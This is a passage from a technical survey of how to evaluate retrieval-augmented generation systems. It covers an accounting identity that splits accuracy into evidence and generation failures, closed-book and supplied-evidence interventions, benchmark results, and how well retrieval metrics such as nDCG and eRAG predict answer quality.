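That check has to cover the final prompt, because evidence can get lost between the ranked list and the generator. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this a packing failure and counts it separately from retrieval and generation failures. Iorsh, Kapitonov and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Domain-Aware Pipeline for Structured Extraction and Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*. Their system had to give the temperature at which the compound NbB₂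 becomes superconducting, which is 9.5 kelvin. The retriever ranked the right paper second, so document recall counts the question as a success, but the passage with the temperature never reached the generator. The generator answered 39.0 kelvin, a figure from another passage.

### The accounting identity

Let *C* be the share of questions for which the generator received complete evidence. Let *a*₁ be its accuracy on those questions and *a*₀ its accuracy on the rest. Then:

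accuracy = *C* × *a*₁ + (1 − *C*) × *a*₀

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 questions and gets these counts:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Incomplete evidence | 15 | 35 | 50 |

Here *C* is 0.5, *a*₁ is 0.9 and *a*₀ is 0.3, so accuracy is 0.45 + 0.15, or 60%. We can use the identity to estimate the gain from each improvement. If a better retriever raised *C* to 0.7, accuracy would be about 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 72%. If a better generator raised *a*₁ to 0.95, accuracy would be about 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 62.5%. This developer would therefore gain more by working on retrieval first.

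Of the 40 wrong answers, 35 lacked complete evidence, but better retrieval would not fix all 35. The generator gets one question in ten wrong even with complete evidence, so if every question had complete evidence, predicted accuracy would be 90%, or 30 more right answers.

Better retrieval helps less when *a*₀ is high. Raising *C* by 10 points adds 10 × (*a*₁ − *a*₀) points of accuracy, which is 6 in this example. If the model could answer 60% of the questions without complete evidence, the same improvement would add only 3 points. The first section showed values of *a*₀ that high, and Joren and colleagues think memory explains most of them.

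The mix of errors also changes as retrieval improves. At *C* = 0.5, 5 of the 40 errors (12.5%) happen with complete evidence. At *C* = 0.7, the figure is 7 of 28 (25%), although the generator is no worse. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) reports that its best embedding model left a higher proportion of generation errors, probably because it had removed many retrieval errors. An evaluator should therefore compare counts of each error type, not shares.

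We can also use the identity to check a paper's diagnosis. With BM25, Iorsh and colleagues' system answered 4 of 100 questions correctly. Its accuracy was 18.2% when the prompt contained a labelled passage, so it got either 2 of 11 or 4 of 22 such questions right. The identity then predicts about 18% accuracy if every prompt contained a labelled passage, and 13% or 22% if the retrieved passages stayed the same but the generator always answered correctly when given a labelled one. They call evidence selection the main bottleneck, but on these figures, fixing either stage alone would leave more than three-quarters of the answers wrong. Their generator was a small model that declined to answer 88% of the questions.

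### Why the predictions can mislead

The identity always holds because it only sorts the questions into two groups. The predictions also assume that *a*₁ and *a*₀ stay the same when *C* changes, which is often false.

Questions for which evidence is hard to retrieve are often hard to answer too, because they tend to involve more facts or more obscure subjects. Suppose the generator would answer only 60% of the 50 questions in the bottom row correctly if given complete evidence. A retriever that completes the evidence for 20 of them then adds 20 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 6 right answers instead of the predicted 12. Accuracy rises to 66%, and perfect retrieval would raise it only to 75%.

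In general, the gain depends on the questions whose evidence becomes complete:

gain in accuracy = increase in *C* × (*b*₁ − *b*₀)

Here *b*₁ and *b*₀ are the accuracy on those questions with and without complete evidence. The evaluator can't get *b*₁ from the logs, because the system has never answered those questions with complete evidence. The error may be small if the retriever missed the evidence for a reason unrelated to difficulty, for example because the passage says "legal tender" instead of "currency".

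Knowing the answer can also lead a search agent to the right documents, because the agent can search for its guess by name. The question then counts towards *a*₁ even though the documents didn't change the answer. This is probably common. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared, and for every model, more than half of the queries used information from the model's own reasoning instead of a search result.

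Raising *C* by retrieving more passages can also lower *a*₁. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that longer lists of passages put the evidence in the prompt more often, but answer quality peaked at a moderate length and then fell. If *C* rises to 0.7 while *a*₁ falls to 0.8, accuracy in the example reaches 65%, compared with 72% if *a*₁ had not fallen.

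### Four interventions

An evaluator can avoid these assumptions by changing one part of the system and running the same questions again.

| Intervention | What changes | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the retriever | The ranking method | The effect of one retriever compared with another, for this generator or agent |
| Supply all the evidence | The labelled documents replace search | How well the generator answers when it doesn't have to find anything |
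| Remove all documents (closed-book) | No search and no text | How much the model can answer from memory or by guessing |
| Delete the evidence | The corpus loses its evidence documents, but search stays on | How the system behaves when it cannot find the answer |

The evaluator should keep the result for each question as well as the average. Two conditions with the same accuracy can get different questions right, and a 5-point gain in accuracy can come from 15% of questions changing from wrong to right while 10% change from right to wrong.

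### Swapping the retriever

Chen and colleagues ran the same agents on BrowseComp-Plus with BM25 and with a stronger embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

| Agent | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with the embedding model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 14.2 |
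| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 |

Every agent improved, so retrieval caused some of the errors with BM25. The size of the gain applies only to this pair of retrievers, and BM25 was poorly configured for such long documents, as explained in the previous section.

A small gain from switching retrievers doesn't rule out a retrieval problem, because both retrievers may miss the same evidence. It also doesn't show that the generator makes poor use of the retrieved documents. Qwen3-32B gained the least, but it hardly searched.

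### Supplying the evidence

GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly in Chen and colleagues' supplied-evidence test. Human annotators reviewed the other 54 questions and confirmed that the documents contained the information needed, so the errors came from GPT-4.1's reasoning. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3%. In 50 of its 139 errors, the evidence was too long for its context window, and it answered 89% of the remaining questions correctly. GPT-4.1 led Qwen3-32B by 25 points when the models had to search but by only 10 with supplied evidence, so most of the 25-point gap came from how they searched.

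The retriever accounts for only part of GPT-4.1's 58-point gap, from 35.4% to 93.5%. When the evidence is supplied, the agent also doesn't have to write queries, decide when to stop or choose which results to trust. GPT-5 scored 70.1% with the same embedding model, partly because it searched more than twice as often as GPT-4.1. The short previews also contribute to the gap. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open full documents, its accuracy rose to 43.6% with the same retriever.

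CMASS gives a similar result for a much stronger model. GPT-6.1 Sol, searching with BM25, got 34 of the 423 questions wrong. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues then turned off its tools and supplied the labelled documents for those 34 questions. If the documents didn't fit in the context window, Sol read them in batches and combined the results.

| Source of the questions | Questions | Wrong with search | Fixed by supplied evidence |
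|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 80 | 12 | 12 |
| Total Recall QA | 68 | 4 | 4 |
| HotpotQA | 204 | 11 | 10 |
| DeepSearchQA | 71 | 7 | 6 |

Giving Sol the evidence fixed 32 of the 34 errors, and a human check confirmed that the other two were Sol's own mistakes. This suggests that Sol rarely fails when it has the evidence. But Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues caution that the result does not show whether Sol had originally failed to find the evidence or had found it and misread it.

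The test also reran only the questions that Sol had got wrong. Agents vary from run to run, so a second attempt with ordinary search would probably have fixed some of them. An evaluator can measure this by rerunning the failed questions with ordinary search and subtracting those fixes from the total. The supplied evidence might have made Sol miss some of the 389 questions it first answered correctly, so it would be a mistake to add the 32 fixes to the original score and report 99.5%.

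Supplying evidence doesn't always help this much. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave small models the passage containing the answer. A model with 7 billion parameters got 14.6% of the questions marked as unknown to it exactly right. Counting partial matches and long-winded correct answers would raise that to about 21%. The study also sorted 2,588 failures from four models. In at least 61% of each model's failures, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage, so better retrieval would do little for such a system.

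### Removing every document

Closed-book tests show how much of its score a model could have got without searching. On CMASS, that amount depends on both the model and the source of the questions.

| Source of the questions | GPT-6.1 Sol, closed-book | GPT-6.1 Sol, with search | Gemma 4 31B, closed-book | Gemma 4 31B, with search | Qwen 3.5 9B, closed-book | Qwen 3.5 9B, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
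| BrowseComp-Plus | 52.5% | 85.0% | 16.3% | 27.5% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSearchQA | 70.4% | 90.1% | 23.9% | 38.0% | 12.7% | 39.4% |
| HotpotQA | 89.7% | 94.6% | 36.8% | 65.7% | 27.5% | 70.1% |

Sol answered 183 of the 204 HotpotQA questions correctly with no documents and 193 with search. Even a perfect retriever could add at most 21 correct answers over using no documents, so Sol's HotpotQA accuracy is nearly useless for comparing retrievers. Qwen's accuracy on the same questions is much more useful, since Qwen gained almost 43 points from search.

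A model can score well closed-book without having memorised the benchmark. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues changed the answers to 16 of the 68 Total Recall QA questions, and Sol answered 59 of the 68 correctly closed-book, so at least seven of its correct answers were to questions whose answers had changed. Sol must have worked those out from general knowledge, because the old answers would have been marked wrong. Whether a model relies on memorised answers or general knowledge makes little difference to a retrieval evaluation, because no document supplied the answer in either case.

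Closed-book scores also depend on how the test is run. The CMASS prompt lets a model say it doesn't know, while the *LiveBrowseComp* prompt tells it to give its best guess. *LiveBrowseComp* also reports pass@4, which counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is right. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each independent attempt would have a pass@4 of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. On the BrowseComp-Plus questions in CMASS, 25 of Qwen's 80 closed-book attempts filled the context window without producing an answer, so its 5.0% score may understate how often it can answer correctly without retrieval.

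The closed-book score also differs from *a*₀, because a system with incomplete evidence still receives some text, which may contain part of the answer or mislead the model.

### Deleting the evidence but leaving search on

The fourth intervention tests how much of its knowledge a model retains after a failed search. *LiveBrowseComp* ran this test on BrowseComp-Plus with six models, and the first section gave the averages. The scores below are pass@4.

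| Model | Closed-book | Search with the evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

All six models did worse with search than without it. The paper attributes this to agents using search mainly to confirm their own guesses and dropping correct guesses that it doesn't confirm. The hard negatives make this more likely, because each question's corpus still contains dozens of pages on similar subjects.

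The prompts probably explain some of the drop. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess, while the standard search prompt told most of them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that follows the second prompt may withhold a correct answer that it can't support, and many users would want it to. Pass@4 counts a withheld answer as wrong. Anyone repeating this test should count withheld and wrong answers separately and use the same instructions about guessing in both conditions.

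This test implies that closed-book accuracy overestimates *a*₀ in the accounting identity for these agents. The evidence-deleted score probably underestimates it, because a real search that fails often returns some of the evidence.

As the first section mentioned, agents often ignored evidence that a search had returned. The share they used within the next three rounds ranged from 24.7% for GLM 5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. Leaving some evidence unused may have been harmless, though, because an agent has little reason to mention a document that supports a clue it has already settled. It may also return to a document after more than three rounds.

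### Questions that a model can't answer from memory

Two agents with different search skills can get similar scores if one answers more questions from memory. On the original BrowseComp questions, MiniMax M2.5 had a pass@4 of 73.0% with tools, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 69.8%. Without tools, MiniMax scored 44.5% and DeepSeek scored 20.4%, so search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek.

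*LiveBrowseComp*, described in the first section, is meant to remove this advantage with 335 questions about recent facts. It also leaves out widely reported events, and all 11 models scored below 2% closed-book. With search, the models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. Their order also changed. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek V3.2 by 68.0% to 51.4% on BrowseComp but lost to it by 33.9% to 37.6% on the new questions.

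Annotators who had not written any of the questions solved 30% of a BrowseComp sample and 31% of a sample of the new questions. This similar difficulty supports the claim that the models' scores fell because they could no longer rely on memory. But all the agents used one commercial search service, which may cover recent, obscure pages badly. Fresh questions also become answerable from memory as newer models train on the facts. They usually need live search, because a fixed corpus collected earlier can't contain the answers, and live search makes it harder to isolate the retriever. Evaluators who work with a company's private documents avoid most of these problems, since public models are unlikely to have trained on them.

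Another approach is to change the facts in the documents. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, replace a key value, such as the date of a concert, with a made-up one and mark an answer as correct only if it matches the altered document. They test each question with three different values, which makes lucky guesses less likely. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 84.9% on the English questions. This method works on a fixed corpus and doesn't become outdated. But it penalises a model for answering from its own correct knowledge instead of a false document, which may be what a user wants.

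### What else supplied evidence changes

The gap in accuracy between ordinary search and supplied evidence can overstate retrieval error, because supplying the evidence also removes the irrelevant text. If that text confused the generator, supplied evidence will fix the error even though the retriever had found everything needed. Tan and colleagues measured the effect of irrelevant text by giving each model five distracting documents and varying their subjects. With distractors about unrelated subjects, Qwen2.5 7B answered 95.3% of the simple Chinese questions correctly. When four of the five were about similar or more general subjects, it answered 80.8% correctly. The larger Qwen2.5 72B fell only from 95.6% to 92.9%.

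Supplying the evidence can also shorten the prompt, but not always. On BrowseComp-Plus, 6.1 evidence documents of average length total about 48,000 tokens, while GPT-4.1's searches returned at most 22,000 tokens of previews. GPT-4.1 therefore probably read more text when the evidence was supplied.

The length and wording of supplied documents can affect answers even when every document is relevant. Zhang, Kim and Deng (2025), in *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*, wrote 6,027 questions about patterns across 182,330 chatbot conversations, such as which topics users in one place raised most. Models ranked ten candidate answers to each question, and the rankings were scored with nDCG. The models received the relevant conversations either in full, at about 1,143 tokens each, or as summaries of about 22 tokens. Qwen3-32B had an nDCG at 1 of 0.72 with the full text and 0.81 with the summaries.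 The strongest model, o4-mini, scored 0.80 and 0.85. Even with the relevant evidence, models can make many errors on questions that combine a large number of documents.

The same study allows a comparison of clean and cluttered evidence. PROBE, the team's retrieval method, writes many short queries for each question. All results below are for o4-mini with summaries.

| Conversations in the prompt | Share of the relevant conversations included | nDCG at 5 |
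|---|---|---|
| 20, all relevant | 34% | 0.85 |
| 50, all relevant | 54% | 0.87 |
| 50, retrieved by PROBE | 35% | 0.79 |
| 500, retrieved by PROBE | 58% | 0.83 |

Twenty relevant conversations led to better answers than 500 retrieved ones that covered more of the evidence. The likely reasons include clutter in the larger set and the retriever finding some kinds of conversation more easily than others, which distorts a count of the most common topics.

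An evaluator can measure the effects of missing evidence and clutter separately by adding an intermediate condition. The evaluator takes the text the retriever returned, adds the missing evidence documents, and removes the lowest-ranked irrelevant passages until the prompt is back to its original length. The gain over the original run measures the effect of the missing evidence, and the further gain from supplying the evidence alone measures the effect of clutter. The supplied-evidence test by Banerjee and colleagues, described earlier, kept some clutter but was not matched to their search condition.

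### Working through one wrong answer

Averages can help set a budget, but a developer fixing a system also has to diagnose individual failures. The order of the checks matters because the early ones take little work and can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Check the reference answer and the grading. A correct answer in an unexpected format is not a failure of the system.
2. Run the question again several times without changing anything. If the answer is sometimes right, compare the text the generator received in the right and wrong runs.
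3. Check the generator's final prompt for every required fact.
4. If a fact is missing, add the text that supports it, keep everything else the same and rerun the question several times.
5. If the answer is now usually right, look for the step where the fact got lost. The corpus may not contain it, no query may have asked for it, the retriever may have ranked it too low, or a length limit may have cut it.
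6. If every fact was already in the prompt, remove the irrelevant passages. If the answer becomes right, clutter was the problem. If it stays wrong, try a stronger generator on the same text.

In the NbB₂ case, the third check would show that the 9.5 kelvin passage was missing, and the fourth would show whether the small generator could pick the right value when the prompt also contained 39.0. If it could not, both the passage selection and the generator need work, and fixing only one would not correct the answer. An evaluator who assigns each error to a single cause will undercount one of them, so failures like this should have their own category.

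## Whether a retrieval score predicts answer quality

Swapping retrievers or supplying the evidence requires rerunning the generator on every question. If a retrieval score reliably predicted answer quality, an evaluator could compare retrievers using only the relevance labels. In tests so far, retrieval scores identify weak retrievers fairly well but are much less useful for choosing among strong ones.

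### Seven sets of documents in 2004

Collins-Thompson, Callan and colleagues (2004) ran an early test in *The Effect of Document Retrieval Quality on Factoid Question Answering Performance*. They had five search systems each return 30 documents or passages for each of 445 TREC questions with short factual answers. They also merged the results of four of those systems and built an ideal set of all the documents known to contain the answer, and only those. Two question-answering systems, JAVELIN and MultiText, then extracted answers from each of the seven sets. In the table, coverage is the share of questions for which the set contained the answer, and the last two columns give the mean reciprocal rank of the first right answer.

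| Source of the documents | Coverage | JAVELIN | MultiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal set | 100% | 0.621 | 0.553 |
| Merged results | 83.2% | 0.321 | 0.311 |
| UMass | 75.7% | 0.246 | 0.337 |
| Waterloo | 75.1% | 0.307 | 0.495 |
| CMU | 74.6% | 0.248 | 0.312 |
| SABIR | 64.0% | 0.236 | 0.274 |
| CLARIT | 44.5% | 0.244 | 0.320 |

Collins-Thompson and colleagues reported a consistent relationship between retrieval quality and the performance of the whole system. Much of that relationship comes from the ideal set, which no real retriever produces. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Over the six real sets, tau between coverage and answer quality is 0.60 for JAVELIN but only 0.07 for MultiText.

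MultiText, Waterloo's system, did best with passages from its own search component, although the merged set covered eight percentage points more of the questions. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the text is in a form the answering system handles well.

### Fifteen retrievers and four answer pipelines

Samuel and colleagues ran a much larger test with language models. They connected each of 15 combinations of search method and reranker to four pipelines that write reports with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The simplest pipeline searches once with the user's request. The second adds two queries of its own, and the third writes ten queries and extracts facts from the results. The fourth searches repeatedly, writing new queries to fill gaps in what it has found.

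The hardest requests came from NeuCLIR, a TREC task with 19 detailed report requests over ten million Chinese, Persian and Russian news articles. The team scored each report by the share of required facts it stated with a citation to a document containing them. They calculated Pearson correlations between retrieval scores and report scores. A Pearson correlation is 1 when the two scores rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. All the retrieval scores cover the first 20 results.

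| Correlation on NeuCLIR | One query | Three queries | Ten queries | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per question, alpha-nDCG | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Per question, fact coverage | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Per question, relevance nDCG | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Per system, alpha-nDCG | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Per system, fact coverage | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
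| Per system, relevance nDCG | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

For individual questions, retrieval scores that count facts predicted the quality of the reports moderately well, while ordinary relevance scores hardly predicted it. On the 55 shorter questions from TREC's 2024 RAG track, relevance scores predicted answer quality better than they had for the reports, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.35, compared with 0.32 to 0.44 for alpha-nDCG. Samuel and colleagues think a single highly relevant document can often answer those questions.

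Fact-based scores lose most of their advantage when results are compared per system. On NeuCLIR, relevance nDCG reached 0.85 for the one-query pipeline, slightly above alpha-nDCG. The paper describes fact-based scores as substantially better on NeuCLIR, but per system that is clearly true only for the ten-query pipeline.

### Per-question and per-system correlations

A per-question correlation treats each pairing of a question and a retriever as one point, so NeuCLIR, with 19 questions and 15 retrievers, gives 285 points. A per-system correlation first averages each retriever's scores over all the questions, which leaves 15 points. The two correlations can disagree completely, as these invented scores show.

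| | Retrieval score, question 1 | Report score, question 1 | Retrieval score, question 2 | Report score, question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Retriever B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Retriever A is better on both questions by both scores, so the average scores rank the retrievers the same way. But across the four retriever-question pairs the correlation is −0.92, because question 1 has easy-to-find documents and is hard to write about, while question 2 is the reverse. Differences like these between questions may explain why relevance nDCG had almost no relation to report quality per question but a strong one per system.

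Someone choosing a retriever needs the per-system correlation. The per-question correlation matters for a running system that has to estimate whether a particular answer is likely to be good.

With only 15 retrievers, the per-system figures are also very uncertain. The usual way to calculate an interval converts the correlation *r* to a quantity *z* whose standard error depends only on the number of points, *n*:

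*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), with standard error 1/√(*n* − 3)

For *r* = 0.29 and *n* = 15, *z* is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.29. The 95% interval is −0.27 to 0.86 for *z*, or −0.26 to 0.70 for the correlation. The pipeline that searches repeatedly could therefore depend on its retriever quite strongly or not at all. Its interval overlaps the one for the one-query pipeline's correlation of 0.81, which runs from 0.51 to 0.93. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the 15 retrievers share components and aren't independent.

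A few data points can also change the correlation substantially. On the 2024 RAG track, the three-query pipeline had one report score of 0.263, about half the next lowest. Removing that point raises the per-system correlation for alpha-nDCG from 0.40 to 0.70.

The headline correlation of 0.81 depends heavily on the weakest retrievers. Removing plain BM25, which was far behind the rest, lowers it to about 0.66. Removing the four retrievers with the lowest alpha-nDCG leaves 11, and among those the correlation is about −0.14. Eleven points are too few to rule out a moderate positive relation, but the result gives no support for using alpha-nDCG to pick the best of them. A developer who has already ruled out the weak candidates faces this same choice among the stronger ones.

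### Pipelines that write their own queries

The correlation is weaker for pipelines that search repeatedly, partly because they don't directly use the ranking being scored. Samuel and colleagues scored each retriever on the original request, but the pipeline adapts its later queries to what it finds. It wrote its best reports with BM25 and a reranker, which had the third-lowest alpha-nDCG of the 15 retrievers. Its report scores also ranged only from 0.49 to 0.57, so random differences between runs could easily hide a real effect.

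In *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) similarly found that retrievers which organise the corpus as a graph had a smaller advantage over plain embedding search when an agent could search several times. The graph methods still did better on complex questions with linked facts.

In the video test, Samuel and colleagues used ten retrievers to find videos about 57 news events, and a model wrote an article from the top ten videos for each event. Retrievers that covered more facts led to articles that covered fewer (a correlation of −0.58) but were more accurate (0.65). The team suggests that the model already had information about these events, which date from 2015 to 2023, and used the videos mainly to verify it. They count the result as support for their general finding because better retrieval still improved accuracy, but it contradicts the specific claim that higher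 fact coverage in the search results predicts higher fact coverage in the answer. The negative correlation may be due to chance, since the articles' coverage varied only from 86.6% to 90.9% and, with ten retrievers, the confidence interval for −0.58 just includes zero.

Results are more consistent when the generator receives a fixed set of documents. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) reports a Kendall's tau of about 0.7 to 0.8 between the fact coverage of the retrieved text and that of the finished report. Scores based on relevance did worse. A score seems to predict answer quality better when it is closer to the text the generator reads.

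### Predicting answers to new questions

A retrieval score that correlates with answer quality on one set of questions may not predict it well on others. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee, 2026) tested this with 11 retrieval systems from TREC's 2025 RAG track and 18 topics. Gemma 3 27B wrote answers from each system's passages. The study fitted simple models to predict answer quality from nDCG at 30, using 17 topics at a time, and tested them on the remaining topic. One version of nDCG used TREC's relevance labels, and the other gave credit only to relevant passages that GPT-4.1 judged to contain evidence for the answer.

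All 60 models had a negative R², about −0.05 to −0.08 in the main setting. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average answer score. That average comes from the left-out answers, which the model has not seen, so even a model that always predicted the average of its training topics would score a little below zero. The result therefore suggests that the retrieval scores added almost no information, not that they were misleading.

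Ghosh and colleagues then used the scores to choose a retriever, picking the one with the best nDCG on some topics and measuring the quality of its answers on others. Under a standard prompt, picking by evidence labels instead of relevance labels lowered answer quality by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is well within chance. Under a prompt that asked for broader coverage of the supported facts, it raised quality by 0.058, with an interval from 0.020 to 0.107. Both runs used the same retrievers, labels and generator, so whether picking by evidence labels gave a better retriever depended on a few sentences in the prompt.

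### Labelling a document by the answer it produces

If labels made by people predict answers poorly, the generator can supply the labels instead. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed a method called eRAG that works as follows:

1. Give the generator the question and one retrieved document.
2. Score its answer against the reference answer.
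3. Use that score as the document's relevance label.
4. Repeat for every document in the list, and calculate precision, nDCG or any other retrieval score from the labels.

They compared this with three other kinds of label, using a small generator (T5-small) that read 50 passages retrieved by BM25. The table gives Kendall's tau, across questions, between precision and the quality of the answer generated from all 50 passages.

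| Source of the labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage contains the answer text | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Wikipedia pages marked by annotators | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Judgments by Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| eRAG | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the annotators. They had marked whole pages, and Salemi and Zamani counted every 100-word passage from a marked page as relevant, including the many that don't help answer the question.

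Each correlation also covers only one retriever, so the correlations don't show whether eRAG picks the better of two. Some of the agreement may come from answers the model has memorized. If a model can answer a question without documents, it will also answer correctly when given any one document, so eRAG labels every document as relevant, and the full list produces a right answer too. T5-small has 60 million parameters and can't store many answers, but the problem is serious for current models. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 90% of the HotpotQA questions in CMASS with no documents, so eRAG would label almost any passage as relevant to those questions.

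eRAG is cheaper than running the generator on the whole list. It took about 40% of the time on average and between 7 and 48 times less memory, because processing 50 short prompts needs far less memory than one prompt 50 times as long.

### Documents that only work together

Testing documents one at a time fails when the answer needs several. *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in RAG Systems* (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2026) gives the example "Who has played more NBA games, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" A passage with only one player's total doesn't answer the question, so eRAG would label it irrelevant unless the model had memorized the other total or guessed correctly.

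Brehme and colleagues measured how often GPT-4.1 recognised evidence passages using three labelling methods. They had it label 600 evidence passages and 600 irrelevant ones from each of several datasets. The table shows the share of evidence passages recognised with each method.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question from the passage alone (eRAG) | 32% | 26% |
| Judge the passage, given the question and the right answer | 54% | 41% |
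| Judge the passage, given those and the whole list of results | 76% | 52% |

Showing the judge the whole list helped most, but the judge still missed almost half of the evidence on MuSiQue. With a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, showing the whole list lowered accuracy on HotpotQA to 67%, from 75% when each passage was judged alone. The test also favours the full-list method, because every list contained both evidence passages. In a real evaluation, the retriever may have found only one of them, and the judge might then reject it because it doesn't seem to lead to an answer.

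UDCG shares eRAG's limitation because it also tests each passage alone. On the Giles question, a generator given only the passage that places Belfast in Northern Ireland would probably decline to answer, so UDCG would give that passage almost no credit. Still, Trappolini and colleagues report that UDCG improves correlation with answer accuracy by up to 36% over traditional scores, which suggests that counting misleading passages helps predict accuracy. A second version of UDCG learns separate weights for each position in the list, but to fit them an evaluator must first collect end-to-end results.

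Other recent work scores the whole set of passages at once. *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) tests this idea inside a reranker and finds that choosing passages as a set tended to help more when a question had a higher ratio of passages needed to passages directly connected to it. The Giles question needs three passages, so its ratio is 3 if only the one on his death counts as directly connected. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) has a language model grade the chosen set from 0 to 4 on questions about the individual documents, how they complement or contradict each other, and how useful they are together.

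Fact labels avoid much of this difficulty. Someone who has already split the Jordan and Bryant question into two required facts can see that each passage supports one of them.

### Comparing answers instead of documents

Alinejad, Kumar and Vahdat (2024), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Component in LLM-Based Question Answering Systems*, have the generator answer each question twice, once from the retrieved passages and once from the labelled evidence. A language model then checks whether the two answers match, so the retrieved passages don't need labels. They tested this on 2,889 questions with one labelled passage each, in a corpus of 21 million passages.

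| Passages retrieved | Recall | Answers matching those from the labelled evidence | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.8% | 64.8% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 79.2% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 78.6% | 79.6% |

With one retrieved passage, recall is well below answer accuracy, mainly because unlabelled passages also contain the answer. For the question of where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, the retriever found a passage placing them in Tulsa, Oklahoma, but the annotators had labelled a different one. With ten passages, recall is above accuracy. Going from five passages to ten raised recall by 7.3 points and accuracy by 1.8.

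Alinejad and colleagues present the matching score as a better measure of the retriever because it follows accuracy closely. This should be expected, since the two measures are nearly the same, except that the matching score uses a generated reference answer instead of a written one. It takes as many resources as an end-to-end test and doesn't show which passage helped. It can also be wrong when the generator misreads the labelled evidence or when a question has several right answers. For example, two actors played Scotty Baldwin's father on *General Hospital*, so two correct answers may not match.

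### More documents, higher recall

Retrieving more documents can lower answer accuracy even though it can't lower recall. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) found that more relevant text led to more useful answers, but that the correlation weakened as the amount of text grew. Salemi and Zamani found that it also weakened with every kind of label, including their own. They attribute this to scoring documents separately when the generator uses them all together. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) kept BM25's top five passages fixed for 2,724 questions and varied only which of them reached the generator and in what order. nDCG predicted answer quality less well when the generator received five passages than when it received one.

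Alinejad and colleagues give an example of a longer list of retrieved passages misleading the generator. The question is which regions hold most of Africa's petroleum and natural gas, and the expected answer is Nigeria and the delta basin. The retriever found the right passage, but its third result described the Horn of Africa, and the generator answered "Nigeria, Horn of Africa". Recall at 5 is still 100% for this question.

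In the largest test of longer lists, *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models between 5 and 100 retrieved Wikipedia passages for 1,500 questions. For most models, accuracy generally rose with the number of passages. The researchers advise developers who can afford it to keep adding passages until the prompt is full.

But the averages hide losses on individual questions. Mistral Large answered about 14% of the questions correctly without documents but incorrectly with them, and its overall accuracy was lower with retrieval. Larger models tended to lose more because they could answer more questions without documents. Cao and colleagues reduced the losses by having the model write a draft answer from memory and including it in the prompt, but this also seemed to lower the best accuracy the models could reach.

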